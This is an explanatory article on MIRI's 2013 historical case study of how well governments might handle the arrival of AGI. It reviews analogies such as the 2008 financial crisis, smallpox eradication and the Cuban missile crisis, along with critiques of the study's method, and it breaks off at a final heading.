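# "How well will policy-makers handle AGI?": MIRI's 2013 study of historical cases

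## Why did MIRI ask how policy-makers would handle AGI, and how was the study done?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable artificial intelligence. In September 2013 it published *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a blog post with the first findings of a small historical study. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, commissioned the study and wrote the post. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, did the research.

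Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), published a month before the study, Muehlhauser listed four possible tests for it, in what he considered rising order of difficulty: passing for human in a half-hour conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree by taking classes, and doing economically important jobs. He leaned towards the jobs test, which comes from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, and thought AGI was still several decades away. The later paper *A Definition of AGI* still starts from the problem that AGI lacks a concrete definition.

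No government had dealt with AGI by 2013, so the evidence had to be indirect. A historical case study examines a past event to learn about another event that resembles it in stated ways. A reference class is a group of past events similar enough to a new one to inform expectations about it. For example, a builder might use earlier jobs as a reference class to estimate how long a new job will take. For AGI, it is hard to say which past events belong in the class.

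MIRI asked how well government policy-makers could be expected to handle the invention of AGI, and what that implies about how to divide effort between reducing AGI risk and other concerns. If governments would take nearly every useful step unprompted, an outside group could do little to help, even if the danger were very large.

That possibility mattered a good deal to MIRI. In April 2013 it had announced that it would cut back its public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI with humane values (MIRI, 2013). A minority of the research budget would go to studying how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. The plan makes sense only if somebody outside government needs to start early. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser explained that he had supported studies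 like this one to test MIRI's assumptions and to understand people who might disagree. He added that cheap, strong tests were hard to find, and that this study had made only small steps towards providing them.

### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser had put the question to readers of the online forum LessWrong by early June 2013, in Muehlhauser (2013), *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He asked whether "elites", which includes corporate leaders as well as people in government, could be trusted to manage human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's own Eliezer Yudkowsky thought special efforts were necessary, and Muehlhauser asked whether elites would manage without them. He first listed some reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and many who had believed AI was near had not taken safety seriously. Elites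 had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. AI might also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

He then set out an "argument for hope", whose basic structure he credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on MIRI's staff. It has three steps:

1. Visible signals will probably precede AI. Conceptual insights often need years of tweaking before they pay off, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games has mostly risen along smooth curves. As AI approaches, machines should reach human level on one task after another at a quickening pace. Observers could also chart how well AI systems improve themselves.
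2. If such signals appear, elites will probably take safety measures. They acted effectively on the risk of asteroid strikes, and they devote large resources to climate change. Selfishness should help too, in a way it may not with climate change, because a disaster with AI would harm the decision-makers themselves. Information also becomes more widely available over time.
3. If elites take safety measures, the measures will be enough. Leaders can find the best expert opinion by simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The designs that are easiest to build may also be easy to direct, early AIs could help to solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races need not be insurmountable.

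Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument, and he cautioned that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. He also noted that it is not deductively valid as stated. One weakness is that each step is only probable, so the steps are less likely to all hold than any one of them is. Suppose each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the steps before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

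His own three reasons for not being comforted match the three steps. He put the chance that AI would come without visible signals at more than 10 per cent. He thought that elites often fail to act effectively even with plenty of warning, and he expected their safety measures to be insufficient. The doubt about signals is the mildest, since someone who accepts it can still think signals likely. It also concerns the course of technology, about which the record of governments provides little evidence. Historical cases can provide evidence about whether officials act on a warning and whether they then do enough.

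Commenters disagreed most sharply over the claim about selfishness. One objected that incentives are misaligned for AI just as they are for climate change, because a developer who slows down bears the loss alone while the whole world shares the danger. Another answered that climate change, unlike AI, is unlikely to kill the person making the decision. The reply was that people do not automatically change their behaviour on hearing that something may kill them, with a colleague who rode motorcycles as the example. The question was not settled, and it came up again in the September study, which lists policy-makers' personal incentives among six features for judging whether a past case resembles the invention of AGI.

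Muehlhauser ended the June post by asking which historical events were analogous to AI risk in important ways. He suggested nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer), asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 financial crisis and large wars. He also asked for books on these cases, studies of how well elites make decisions in general, and evidence on whether the growth of information over the past century had improved those decisions.

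Forecasts of how policy-makers will handle AGI depend heavily on the choice of analogy. One person who replied asked whether AI was like CFCs, carbon dioxide or computer hacking. A ban on CFCs was cheap and worked. There is a known remedy for carbon dioxide, but it costs too much for politicians to adopt. Governments and banks badly want a solution to hacking but do not know of one. Someone who expects AGI to resemble CFCs will be far more hopeful than someone who expects it to resemble hacking, and neither can show in advance which comparison is right.

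### What people had already said

On 15 June 2013 Muehlhauser followed up with *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions he had compiled with two MIRI interns. His own answer was "probably not", and he thought the question deserved more investigation. He warned that the quotations didn't represent any particular group and weren't strong evidence about the right answer.

Yudkowsky is the first pessimist cited, though the evidence for his pessimism is thin. It is a quotation from a 2009 comment in which he denied that any political or competitive system could make a world of squabbling AIs safer than one unified attempt to get AI right. Muehlhauser took this to imply that Yudkowsky was extremely sceptical of political elites. A reader fairly replied that the danger of competing AIs does not by itself show that elites would manage AI badly.

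The cryptographer Wei Dai had made a fuller argument in the comments on the earlier post. Some ways of controlling an AI, such as reward and punishment, trade, and the law, work as long as it is no smarter than people. Dai expected these to succeed for a while and give elites a false sense of security, so that investment in more capable AI would rise and research into stronger forms of control would fall. Controlling a superhuman AI would need a different kind of approach, such as building an AI that shares human values, and Dai thought this required philosophical work with a long lead time. By the time elites saw the need, even an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would come too late.

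The economist James Miller worried that rival powers would race to build AI. In his book *Singularity Rising*, he imagines that the American and Chinese militaries can each develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and that going quickly raises the risk of destroying the world. If China goes slowly, the United States can greatly improve its chance of finishing first by going quickly. If China goes quickly, the United States may hurry to avoid losing. China faces the same choice, so both may rush even though both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both sides understand the danger. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely but, as Muehlhauser noted, did not explain why.

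Among the optimists, Paul Christiano, who had co-written mathematical research on Friendly AI, described the course of events he expected. In his account, people realize, perhaps years ahead, that AGI is coming, and researchers and governments turn to its social effects and safety. Control problems arrive in order of difficulty, so whoever faces a hard one has already dealt with a slightly easier one at slightly lower stakes. Badly controlled systems are also worth less to their owners, which gives developers an economic reason to fix them. Christiano also listed what could go wrong.

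Dai's pessimistic case and Christiano's optimistic one both allow for gradual progress with plenty of warning. They differ on whether practice on weaker systems prepares people for stronger ones, and the history of governments is little help in answering that technical question. Miller's worry is easier to study using history, because states have faced races and failures of cooperation before.

The other prominent optimist was Sinick. He was surprised by how often people avert bad outcomes. For example, the world held more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, but states had used only two. An AI catastrophe would threaten people now alive, so even those with no concern for the far future would have a motive to prevent it. He argued that power tends to go to the most rational people, and increasingly so. He also expected information about the dangers of AI to spread and more people to have time to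 check for risks. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, as far as he knew, had not done much double-checking before dismissing the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Readers corrected him by citing a careful Los Alamos analysis of the question, though it is dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs.

Except for the point about averted disasters, Sinick meant his arguments to show that humanity would respond to AI risk about as well as it could, not that the risk was low. For example, people might correctly see that building an AI would almost certainly cause extinction, ban it, and still have the ban fail within the next 10,000 years. For MIRI's purposes, the quality of the response was what mattered, because extra effort can reduce the danger only where the default response falls short.

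So Sinick, who examined the cases for MIRI, was on record as an optimist, while Muehlhauser, who commissioned him, was on record as a moderate pessimist. One advantage of this arrangement is that a worrying result from Sinick would be hard to attribute to a wish to confirm MIRI's views. But each had already cited historical examples to support his own view. Muehlhauser had cited the financial crisis and climate change, and Sinick had cited the restraint in using nuclear weapons. All three subjects are among the study's cases.

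### Research by email

MIRI asked Sinick to examine and summarise how policy-makers had handled past events analogous in some ways to the invention of AGI. He and Muehlhauser did the work by correspondence, and MIRI promised beforehand to publish the whole exchange with minor editing. Sinick had done the same at GiveWell with his emails about insecticide-treated bed nets. Promising this in advance makes it harder to drop an inconvenient case unnoticed, and publishing the exchange lets readers see how much reading each judgement is based on.

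In a companion project, here called the planning study, MIRI had Sinick look at past attempts to plan for future decades. It ran in the same way and also appeared in September 2013. According to *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Sinick, 2013), the aim was to develop the strongest form of the objection to MIRI's mission that nobody can know what to do about AI so far in advance.

In the emails from the planning study, which Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) released under the same title, Muehlhauser proposed cases, and Sinick took a quick look at each and recommended either going deeper or moving on. Muehlhauser called these quick looks "shallow investigations". On 28 June he sent a list of about ten cases. On 1 July Sinick reported on three of them within an hour: China's one-child policy, Cold War efforts to win decades later, for instance through mathematics education, and scientists who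 had concealed dangerous discoveries. For the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA, he read the Wikipedia article and its references, and told Muehlhauser he had nothing substantive to say.

Muehlhauser did not always accept Sinick's quick verdicts. Sinick wanted to dismiss *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources, largely because its authors were young and had weak credentials. Muehlhauser asked him to find out what the book had got wrong, and Sinick changed his mind after reading it.

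MIRI published both studies after only a few cases each, accepting that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It wanted to hear whether readers found the projects valuable and how to improve them before doing more work. MIRI counted both posts among its nine "in-depth" analyses of 2013, which typically took between 10 and 60 hours each.

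## Which past events did the study examine, and what did it find?

Sinick looked at seven past cases, some in much more depth than others. He compared the 2008 financial crisis and the eradication of smallpox with AGI on a full list of features. He set aside climate change and geomagnetic storms because of one or two of those features, and looked only briefly at cyberwarfare, the ozone layer and the Cuban missile crisis. The clearest finding came from the financial crisis and was mildly discouraging.

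### Six features for comparing cases

To decide which events were comparable, Muehlhauser and Sinick drew up six features of the invention of AGI. They thought a past case that shared most of them could shed light on how policy-makers would deal with AGI. In plain words, MIRI's list is:

1. AGI may become a major threat at a time that is hard to predict.
2. The world may have very little experience of AGI when it becomes a threat.
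3. A good outcome may require solving a hard global coordination problem, in which many actors must work together though each may gain by not doing its part.
4. Adequate preparation may take a great deal of careful effort beforehand.
5. The people who make policy have strong personal reasons to get it right.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people all over the world.

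Muehlhauser referred readers to the emails for the reasoning behind the list, but the point of each feature is fairly easy to see. If nobody knows when a threat will arrive, officials cannot plan backward from a deadline and can always put off the expense for another year. Programmers fixing the year 2000 bug, by contrast, knew the exact date.

Lack of experience matters because institutions learn much from their failures, and early estimates of a new danger can be far off. Sinick found an example in the planning study. A 1975 report on the safety of American nuclear power plants, led by Norman Rasmussen, predicted one core-damage accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. In emails released with Muehlhauser, Sinick noted that reactors had run for only about 500 years in total when the Three Mile Island accident happened. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that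 early would have been about 2.5 per cent. Sinick acknowledged that the accident could have been a fluke, and the report had not covered the type of reactor at Three Mile Island.

Global coordination is on the list because a government that understands a danger may still be unable to avoid it alone, as in Miller's imagined race between the United States and China. The need for advance work matters because slow recognition does little harm when officials can fix a problem within months of noticing it, but could be fatal when the fix takes decades, as Dai expected for an AI that shares human values.

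Incentives and stakes affect how hard people try. A government that neglects a problem that barely affects its members may still be able to handle one that threatens their lives. It is more worrying when people with a great deal to lose fail, because lack of motive cannot explain the failure. Muehlhauser hedged the first four features with "may" but stated as fact that policy-makers have strong incentives, although readers of his June post had disputed this.

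A past case can be informative without matching AGI on every point. If policy-makers failed at a problem easier than AGI, despite having just as much reason to succeed, that is a reason for pessimism about AGI. Success at an easier problem is only a weak reason for optimism.

The table sets the seven cases against the six features. A dash means that MIRI gave no assessment.

| Case | Unpredictable timing | Little experience | Global coordination | Work in advance | Personal incentives | Global stakes |
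|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | Yes, though crises recur | New only in degree | Hard, but national | Unclear | Mixed | Smaller, but substantial |
| Climate change | – | – | – | – | Much weaker | Much smaller |
| Geomagnetic storms | – | – | – | – | – | Far too small |
| Smallpox eradication | No | Partly | Yes, but of a different kind | Mostly done before the campaign | Some, to save money | Yes |
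| Cyberwarfare | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cuban missile crisis | – | – | – | – | Strong | Large, even at a 1% chance of war |

### The 2008 financial crisis

Sinick based his view of the crisis on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder, a vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve under President Clinton. Blinder gives seven main causes. The prices of houses and some securities had risen too far, and there was too much borrowing throughout the financial system and the economy. Mortgage lenders behaved disgracefully, financial firms created complex, unregulated securities based on the bad mortgages, and the agencies that rated those securities did their job very badly. Regulation was lax, because the law had gaps and regulators performed poorly. Many firms also paid their staff in ways that encouraged huge gambles.

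Muehlhauser thought the 2008 financial crisis matched AGI on timing almost by definition, since financial crises are unexpected. But they also happen with some regularity, and the 2008 crisis was unprecedented only in degree. It was less like AGI in that regulators had earlier crises to learn from, while policy-makers facing AGI may have nothing similar.

The crisis had largely American causes, so preventing it would have taken national rather than global coordination. Muehlhauser still considered the analogy fairly strong. Sinick's reason for the comparison was that the causes were diffuse and many distinct classes of actors were responsible. To take examples from Blinder's list, a lender that gave up bad mortgages could have lost business to its rivals, and it would not have changed the rating agencies, the regulators or the bonuses. Sinick had not studied the crisis closely enough to tell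 how much careful advance work prevention would have required.

The financial crisis resembles AGI least in the incentives people had to prevent it. It was a matter of life and death for almost nobody involved. Many people in finance had no incentive to avert it, and some of the key figures received large bonuses. Government officials plausibly did want to avoid a crisis to protect their reputations, and many interest groups suffer when one happens. Muehlhauser judged the crisis smaller in scale than an AGI disaster, but closer to it than the other risks Sinick had looked at. He must have been leaving out the nuclear war that the Cuban missile crisis might have started.

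Sinick concluded that the poor decisions before the crisis were "a small but significant challenge" to optimism about how governments will deal with AI. One reason was that, if future generations are not counted, the damage was not trivial even compared with that of an AI disaster.

He also pointed out that the crisis hurt a very broad range of people, apparently including a large fraction of those in power. A recession is bad for most businesses and most workers, yet they failed to recognise the problem, coordinate and prevent it. This bears on Sinick's own argument in June that self-interest would move people to prevent an AI catastrophe, because a similar, though weaker, motive was not enough in 2008.

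Sinick's remaining reason was that the causes of the failure could easily recur with AI. Several key figures seem to have been overconfident and to have neglected tail risk, the chance of an unlikely but very damaging outcome. For example, he wrote that Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, and others ignored warnings about excessive leverage (investing with too much borrowed money) from Brooksley Born, who headed the US regulator of futures markets in the late 1990s. He qualified the lesson he drew from this with "if true".

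A single ignored warning is weak evidence that officials generally neglect tail risks, because people pick such cases in hindsight, knowing the warning proved right. In the planning emails, Sinick had guessed that there were plenty of cases in which people ignored a risk. To test for a general pattern, a researcher would also have to count the warnings officials heeded and the false alarms they rightly dismissed.

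Sinick's other explanation for the failure was that some risks fell under no existing agency's remit, so officials could tell themselves that the problem was somebody else's job. He compared this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others who could help are present, and to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it.

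In his view, whether this would happen with AI depends on how large people believe the risk to be. Someone who thinks it is large may decide that they have to deal with it if nobody else does, because otherwise they will die. Someone who thinks it is small may agree that somebody ought to act but still leave it to others, which can be disastrous even if the risk really is small. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 300 million people amounts to 3 million expected deaths, which would justify an enormous public effort. For each official, though, it is a 1 per cent chance of dying, and many people live with risks of that size. Strong personal incentives therefore do not protect against neglect of tail risk, because they motivate only people who already take the risk seriously.

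How much the 2008 financial crisis should worry us about AGI depends a good deal on incentives. If AGI would plainly endanger decision-makers themselves, they will have better reasons for caution than bankers had in 2008. The crisis is a closer parallel if developers' incentives are misaligned, as one reader of the June post argued. Muehlhauser warned that firm conclusions about the crisis would require consulting many more sources.

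### The cases set aside

In June, Muehlhauser had cited climate change as something elites had handled badly. People began to see it as a potential problem in the early 1970s, when it was unclear whether human activity would warm the planet through carbon emissions or cool it through smog. In 1990 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, reported substantial warming caused by greenhouse gases, and by 2001 the scientific consensus was strong. Policy-makers therefore had a long warning, much as they would with AI according to the argument for hope.

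MIRI nevertheless expected climate change to provide only limited insight, mainly because its harm falls disproportionately on disadvantaged people in poor countries. Policy-makers therefore have much less personal incentive to prevent it than they would have to prevent harm from AGI.

The expected damage also seemed much smaller. Muehlhauser estimated that the poorest people would lose about 20 per cent of GDP a year in the median case, and expected economic growth to reduce the harm. He quoted an estimate by the economist Indur Goklany that warming would account for only 13 per cent of deaths from hunger, malaria and extreme weather through 2085.

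That left the tail risk of climate change as the part that might resemble AGI. Muehlhauser considered a temperature rise at the 95th percentile of the forecasts for 2100, meaning that the forecasts give only a 5 per cent chance of a larger rise. Few scientists with relevant credentials seemed to think that even this would do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable. He also quoted the IPCC's view that human activity had "virtually no chance" of causing a runaway greenhouse effect like that on Venus.

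Removing climate change from the evidence weakens both the optimistic and pessimistic arguments, but probably the pessimistic one more. The optimistic argument had cited the large resources that elites devote to climate change. But a weak response to a problem that mainly harms other people is unsurprising, and it does not show that governments would neglect a threat to themselves. Whatever they do spend on such a problem is, if anything, mildly encouraging.

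Geomagnetic storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field caused by activity on the sun. Large ones, such as the Carrington Event of 1859, are infrequent but could seriously damage satellites and critical infrastructure. Sinick found estimates of the expected loss that ranged from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the top figure comes to only $1.5 trillion over 50 years, less than an eighth of the roughly $13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans alone. Muehlhauser treated a crisis of that size as roughly a once-in-50-years event, and he concluded that the storms were far too small to belong in a reference class with AGI.

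Later work on solar storms fits this ranking but leaves the worst case uncertain. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated in *Counting the economic cost* that a hypothetical major storm would cause $2.4 trillion in losses worldwide over five years, averaged across three levels of severity. Weighted by the storm's probability, the expected loss was $17 billion, which implies a probability of about 0.7 per cent. David Roodman, who studied the subject for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought an often-cited estimate of a 12 per cent chance per decade of an extreme storm was too high. But he stressed that big storms come only about once a decade while good data go back only 30 to 150 years, depending on the indicator, and that scientists have a limited understanding of how power grids respond. He would not rule out a significant risk of storms extreme enough to cause great suffering.

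Smallpox failed as a comparison for a different reason, since its scale was never in doubt. It killed more than 500 million people over several millennia and was still killing about 2 million a year by 1966. A decades-long global effort eradicated it in 1979. But the disease was thousands of years old when the campaign began, so it surprised nobody. No one had eradicated a disease worldwide before, but several countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, which gave the campaign considerable experience to draw on. Most of the preparatory work was complete before the campaign began.

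Countries free of smallpox had a reason to help eradicate it, because they had to keep immunising their citizens in case the virus returned. The United States spent about $100 million on routine smallpox vaccinations in 1968, and eradication would end that expense. The campaign solved a difficult global coordination problem, but governments knew the disease, had methods that had already worked, and stood to save money. All of these conditions may be absent with AGI, and MIRI called smallpox only somewhat analogous to it.

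### Three quick looks

Muehlhauser thought the remaining three cases needed more study before he could offer even "initial thoughts" on them. On cyberwarfare, Sinick found that experts disagree significantly about the nature and scope of the risks. Forming a well-informed view would probably take dozens of hours of research. Until then, it is hard to judge whether governments have responded well, because whether a modest response is adequate depends on the size of the danger.

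For CFCs, Sinick summarised the first 100 pages of one book, *Ozone Crisis*. Policy-makers may have solved this global risk surprisingly quickly, although people dispute whether they acted soon enough. If closer study confirms the favourable view, this could be the best evidence for optimism among the seven cases, since governments would have worked together to deal with a newly discovered danger. Sinick had read too little to tell, and Muehlhauser recommended investigating further.

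In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Sinick looked at how leaders handled existing weapons, not at how governments had managed the invention of the bomb. He found it difficult to estimate how likely the crisis was to become a global nuclear war, but policy-makers appeared to have made many poor decisions before and during it. Even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1 per cent, he argued, the risk was great enough to make their conduct evidence against elites handling the creation of AI well. He noted that, unlike in the case of climate change, the leaders had strong personal incentives to avoid disaster.

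The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that the leaders behaved well, although in June Sinick himself had found the rarity of nuclear attacks encouraging. Peace would have been 99 per cent likely if careful leaders had kept the chance of war to 1 per cent, and still 70 per cent likely if reckless leaders had let it reach 30 per cent, so it is only about 1.4 times as probable under careful leaders. The leaders' decisions are better evidence, provided a historian can establish what they knew when they made them. Muehlhauser called Sinick's conclusion a guess and asked readers not to take it too seriously before a more thorough investigation.

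### Cases named but not studied

MIRI ended with seven further subjects that a researcher could investigate:

- the 2003 Iraq War
- how often dictators lose power or their lives through "unforced errors"
- nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries
- recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources
- molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects with molecular precision
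- near-Earth objects, such as asteroids
- pandemics and potential pandemics, such as HIV and SARS

The item about dictators stands out because it concerns a frequency rather than a single event. It would also be a good test of incentives, because few people have a stronger personal reason to avoid mistakes than a ruler who may die from them. If dictators often fall through avoidable errors, the desire to survive does not reliably produce good judgement. Sinick had made a related point in his comments for *Elites and AI*, where he was encouraged that assassins kill political leaders much less often than one might expect.

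Like AGI, recombinant DNA and molecular nanotechnology are new technologies whose dangers people discussed early. Nuclear proliferation involves the kind of rivalry between states that worried Miller, and a new pandemic can arrive with little warning and require many countries to act together. Near-Earth objects matter because *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* based its argument for hope partly on the record with asteroids, which Sinick had not yet checked.

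## How much weight can the findings bear?

Even provisional findings depend on which cases researchers include and how closely they examine them, and the study can be criticized on both points.

### Leaving out small disasters

MIRI dropped geomagnetic storms because the expected losses were too small. But the study aimed to learn how officials behave, so the size of a risk matters only if it changes what they do. Small expected losses would be a sound reason to drop a case if the aim were to rank dangers.

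A government that neglects a minor risk may not neglect a major one, since a head of government deals with a threat of war in person but leaves the safety of power grids to a regulator. Neglect can also be sensible if officials have something worse to worry about. Still, a researcher can allow for this by asking whether the response was in proportion to the risk. Sinick thought tail risk might be crucial with AI. Storms would have been a good test of how governments treat it, because severe storms are rare and someone has to pay for protection long before they come. MIRI estimated what storms might cost but did not report what any government had done about them.

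It is also unclear how high the stakes must be for a case to qualify. MIRI thought storms far too small because they would cost much less than the 2008 financial crisis. But it included the crisis, which was itself tiny compared with a disaster that might kill everyone. Requiring stakes like those of AGI would leave almost no cases to study.

Weak incentives are a better reason to discount a case. A likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, can show why. Suppose the claim is that officials handle even grave threats to themselves badly. Climate change mostly harms other people, so a poor response to it is likely whether or not the claim is true. If the chance of a poor response is 90 per cent when the claim is true and 80 per cent when it is false, the ratio is only about 1.1. Reckless decisions during the Cuban missile crisis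 are stronger evidence, because leaders who are good at protecting themselves should make fewer of them. If the corresponding chances are 60 per cent and 40 per cent, the ratio is 1.5. These numbers are invented, but any plausible numbers will give the missile crisis the higher ratio.

The Cuban evidence is also limited because survival was not the leaders' only motive. They wanted to avoid losing the confrontation as well as to avoid a war.

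### One book at a time

MIRI relied most on the case of the 2008 financial crisis, and Sinick took his account of it from Blinder's book. Other accounts suggest different lessons. In July 2013 Sinick had summarised Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* for the planning study. As Sinick put it in his emails with Muehlhauser, each cause of the crisis seemed common by itself, including perverse incentives, inadequate regulation and neglect of tail risk. Other safeguards would ordinarily have made up for any one of them, and the crisis was so severe because they all happened to coincide. On this view the crisis was partly bad luck, which makes it weaker evidence of how governments normally perform.

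A reader of MIRI's post on LessWrong recommended *Why did so many people make ex post bad decisions*, a research review that attributes those decisions to over-optimism about house prices. It gives little weight to asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows more than the other. If that is right, stronger personal incentives might not have helped much, because people who sincerely expect prices to keep rising see no danger to avoid. This would be more worrying for AGI than greed, since people can be sincerely overconfident even when their own lives are at stake.

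MIRI also had no rule for combining cases. It did not weight the six features, say how many a case must share, or explain what to conclude if the financial crisis supports pessimism and the ozone layer supports optimism. One possible rule is to give each case a likelihood ratio and multiply them. Suppose the financial crisis favours pessimism by a factor of 1.2 and Cuba favours it by 1.5, while the ozone layer favours optimism by 1.5. Cuba and the ozone layer cancel out, leaving 1.2 in favour of pessimism. But multiplying assumes that the cases are independent. The American government played a large part in all three, so the same national habits could affect every result.

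In MIRI's defence, it claimed only that the financial crisis gave "some small reason to be concerned". Such a modest claim does not need an elaborate method, but MIRI's reading of the crisis still has to be roughly right.

### The *Limits to Growth* reversal

Sinick's change of mind about *The Limits to Growth* during the planning study is direct evidence of how far a shallow investigation can go wrong. When he sent Muehlhauser his first impressions on 17 June 2013, he thought the authors lacked a record of good work and had overlooked the obvious point that people can replace a scarce resource with another. He therefore thought the book was too weak for its track record to count for much.

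Muehlhauser asked Sinick to check the claim about the authors. On 22 June Sinick reported that the three whose ages he could find had been about 27 to 31, and that two of the four had not finished their doctorates. He considered the investigation complete. He had also drawn a lesson for MIRI, whose team was similarly young and inexperienced.

Muehlhauser replied the same day that Sinick still had not established whether the book was wrong. He asked whether the authors had missed the point about substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Sinick then browsed a synopsis of the book's 30-year update. He was just as unimpressed and thought its evidence looked cherry-picked.

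On 7 July, after reading most of the original book, Sinick reversed his judgement. The authors discussed substitution at length in chapter 4. Their main claim was that if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. Sinick was now "very impressed" by the care they had taken, and thought that both critics and advocates had seriously misrepresented them. MIRI's published summary added that the book made no significant predictions that had turned out to be wrong.

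Sinick mistakenly relied on the book's reputation, and reading more summaries did not correct the error. Anyone who looks only briefly at a famous event runs the same risk, because the common account is the easiest to find. The risk is greatest for the judgements on cyberwarfare, the ozone layer and the Cuban missile crisis.

One first impression did hold up. Sinick's first email about Svante Arrhenius, who modelled global warming in the 1890s, said that Arrhenius underestimated how fast carbon emissions would grow and wrongly expected warming to benefit people. The published summary includes both errors. Two cases are too few to estimate how often quick verdicts fail, but the one complete reversal is reason to doubt any single verdict.

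### Cases and incentives that readers raised

One reader of MIRI's post called the invention of nuclear weapons "overwhelmingly" the best case study. Like AGI, the bomb came from a new scientific insight, had enormous potential for good and harm, and raised fears for human survival. A country could develop it in secret, and a lead of less than a year would bring a very large advantage. The Manhattan Project is also extensively documented.

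The best reply came from the same reader, who pointed out that the world was already at war. A government that fears an enemy will get the bomb first may accept risks it would refuse in peacetime. The Manhattan Project may therefore be a good guide to AGI only if governments believe they are in a race. That is a reason to study other cases as well, but it does not explain why MIRI assessed smallpox in detail and left out the bomb.

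Another reader asked about the World Wars, noting that establishment figures such as John Maynard Keynes had predicted the second one decades in advance. Muehlhauser had himself suggested large wars as a case to study in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* Such wars would show whether leaders act on a long warning when their own countries are in danger. One difference from AGI is that governments had centuries of experience with war. To avoid selection bias, a fair test would also have to count predicted wars that leaders prevented, which attract much less attention than wars that broke out.

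A third objection was that MIRI had not emphasised one way in which the financial crisis resembled AGI. People were making money during the boom and did not want it to end, and systems just short of AGI will be very profitable too. The reader added that the boom drew people with technical skills into making money when they might have worked on reducing the risk. Christiano's point that badly controlled systems are worth less to their owners partly answers this, since companies then have a commercial reason to pay for safety. But they have that reason only for faults that customers or owners notice before a disaster. Buyers of mortgage securities also wanted safe products, and they accepted the rating agencies' word that they were getting them.

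MIRI used incentives to distinguish AI from climate change. The most damaging objection came from a commenter on the June post, who thought incentives were as badly aligned for AI as for climate change. The commenter added that people with something to gain from playing down climate change do so, and that the same had been true of AI risk. The best reply was that an AI developer's own life is at stake.

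Both sides can be right. A self-interested developer weighs the loss of one life, not eight billion, and so has more reason to be cautious about AGI than about climate change, but far less than the danger warrants.

If policy-makers' incentives are weak in practice, climate change becomes a closer match for AGI, and MIRI's main reason for setting that case aside no longer holds.

### Gwern's argument from nuclear history

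Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, discussed the atomic bomb in *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* (2014). In the story, a country called Nacirema develops a revolutionary technology 70 years from now and uses an early version abroad, killing hundreds of thousands of people. Experts expect a hostile rival to need at least a decade to copy it. A celebrated scientist proposes an ultimatum: the rival must accept inspections or be destroyed. Others suggest treaties, a United Nations agency or sharing the technology. Politicians do nothing meaningful, the rival succeeds in half the expected time, and an arms race begins. Gwern then reveals that the story is set 70 years in the past. Nacirema is "American" spelled backwards, and the technology is nuclear fission.

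Gwern argues that the bomb was an easy test for politicians. The physics was well established, eminent experts had given warnings, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon could do. AGI will be harder to understand, and a clear warning is less likely to come in time. If politicians failed with the bomb, they will probably fail with AGI too.

Sinick was optimistic because states had used only two nuclear weapons, but Gwern argued that survivors tend to forget how close they came to disaster, and that surviving a policy does not show it was a good one. A commenter in the June discussion had answered a similar worry by arguing that a nuclear conflict would have left plenty of people to observe it, so its absence is real evidence. That is a fair answer to the charge that only survivors can look back, but it does not rule out luck or show that policy-makers deserve the credit. Another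 commenter pointed out that some of the restraint came from relatively junior people, such as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who treated an alarm from the early warning system as a malfunction.

Gwern's argument is weakest on the ultimatum. One reader replied that enforcing it would have required inspectors in every research institution, in allied countries as well as hostile ones, and a permanent willingness to destroy anyone who resisted. In this reader's view, leaders were right to reject the plan even if they did so out of inertia. Gwern answered that inspectors could have concentrated on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore and specialised equipment, and that the Cold War was the more dangerous choice. Another reader, citing William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that John von Neumann, the model for the scientist, had advocated a surprise attack, and that it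 was Bertrand Russell who suggested an ultimatum, with world government as the aim.

Rejecting a terrible plan is not a failure of judgement, but none of the other proposals leaders had prevented the arms race either. Nuclear history therefore supports pessimism about stopping a race between rival powers. It gives less reason for pessimism about controlling a dangerous technology once it exists, since governments later reduced their stockpiles and made some effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

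### What better evidence would cost

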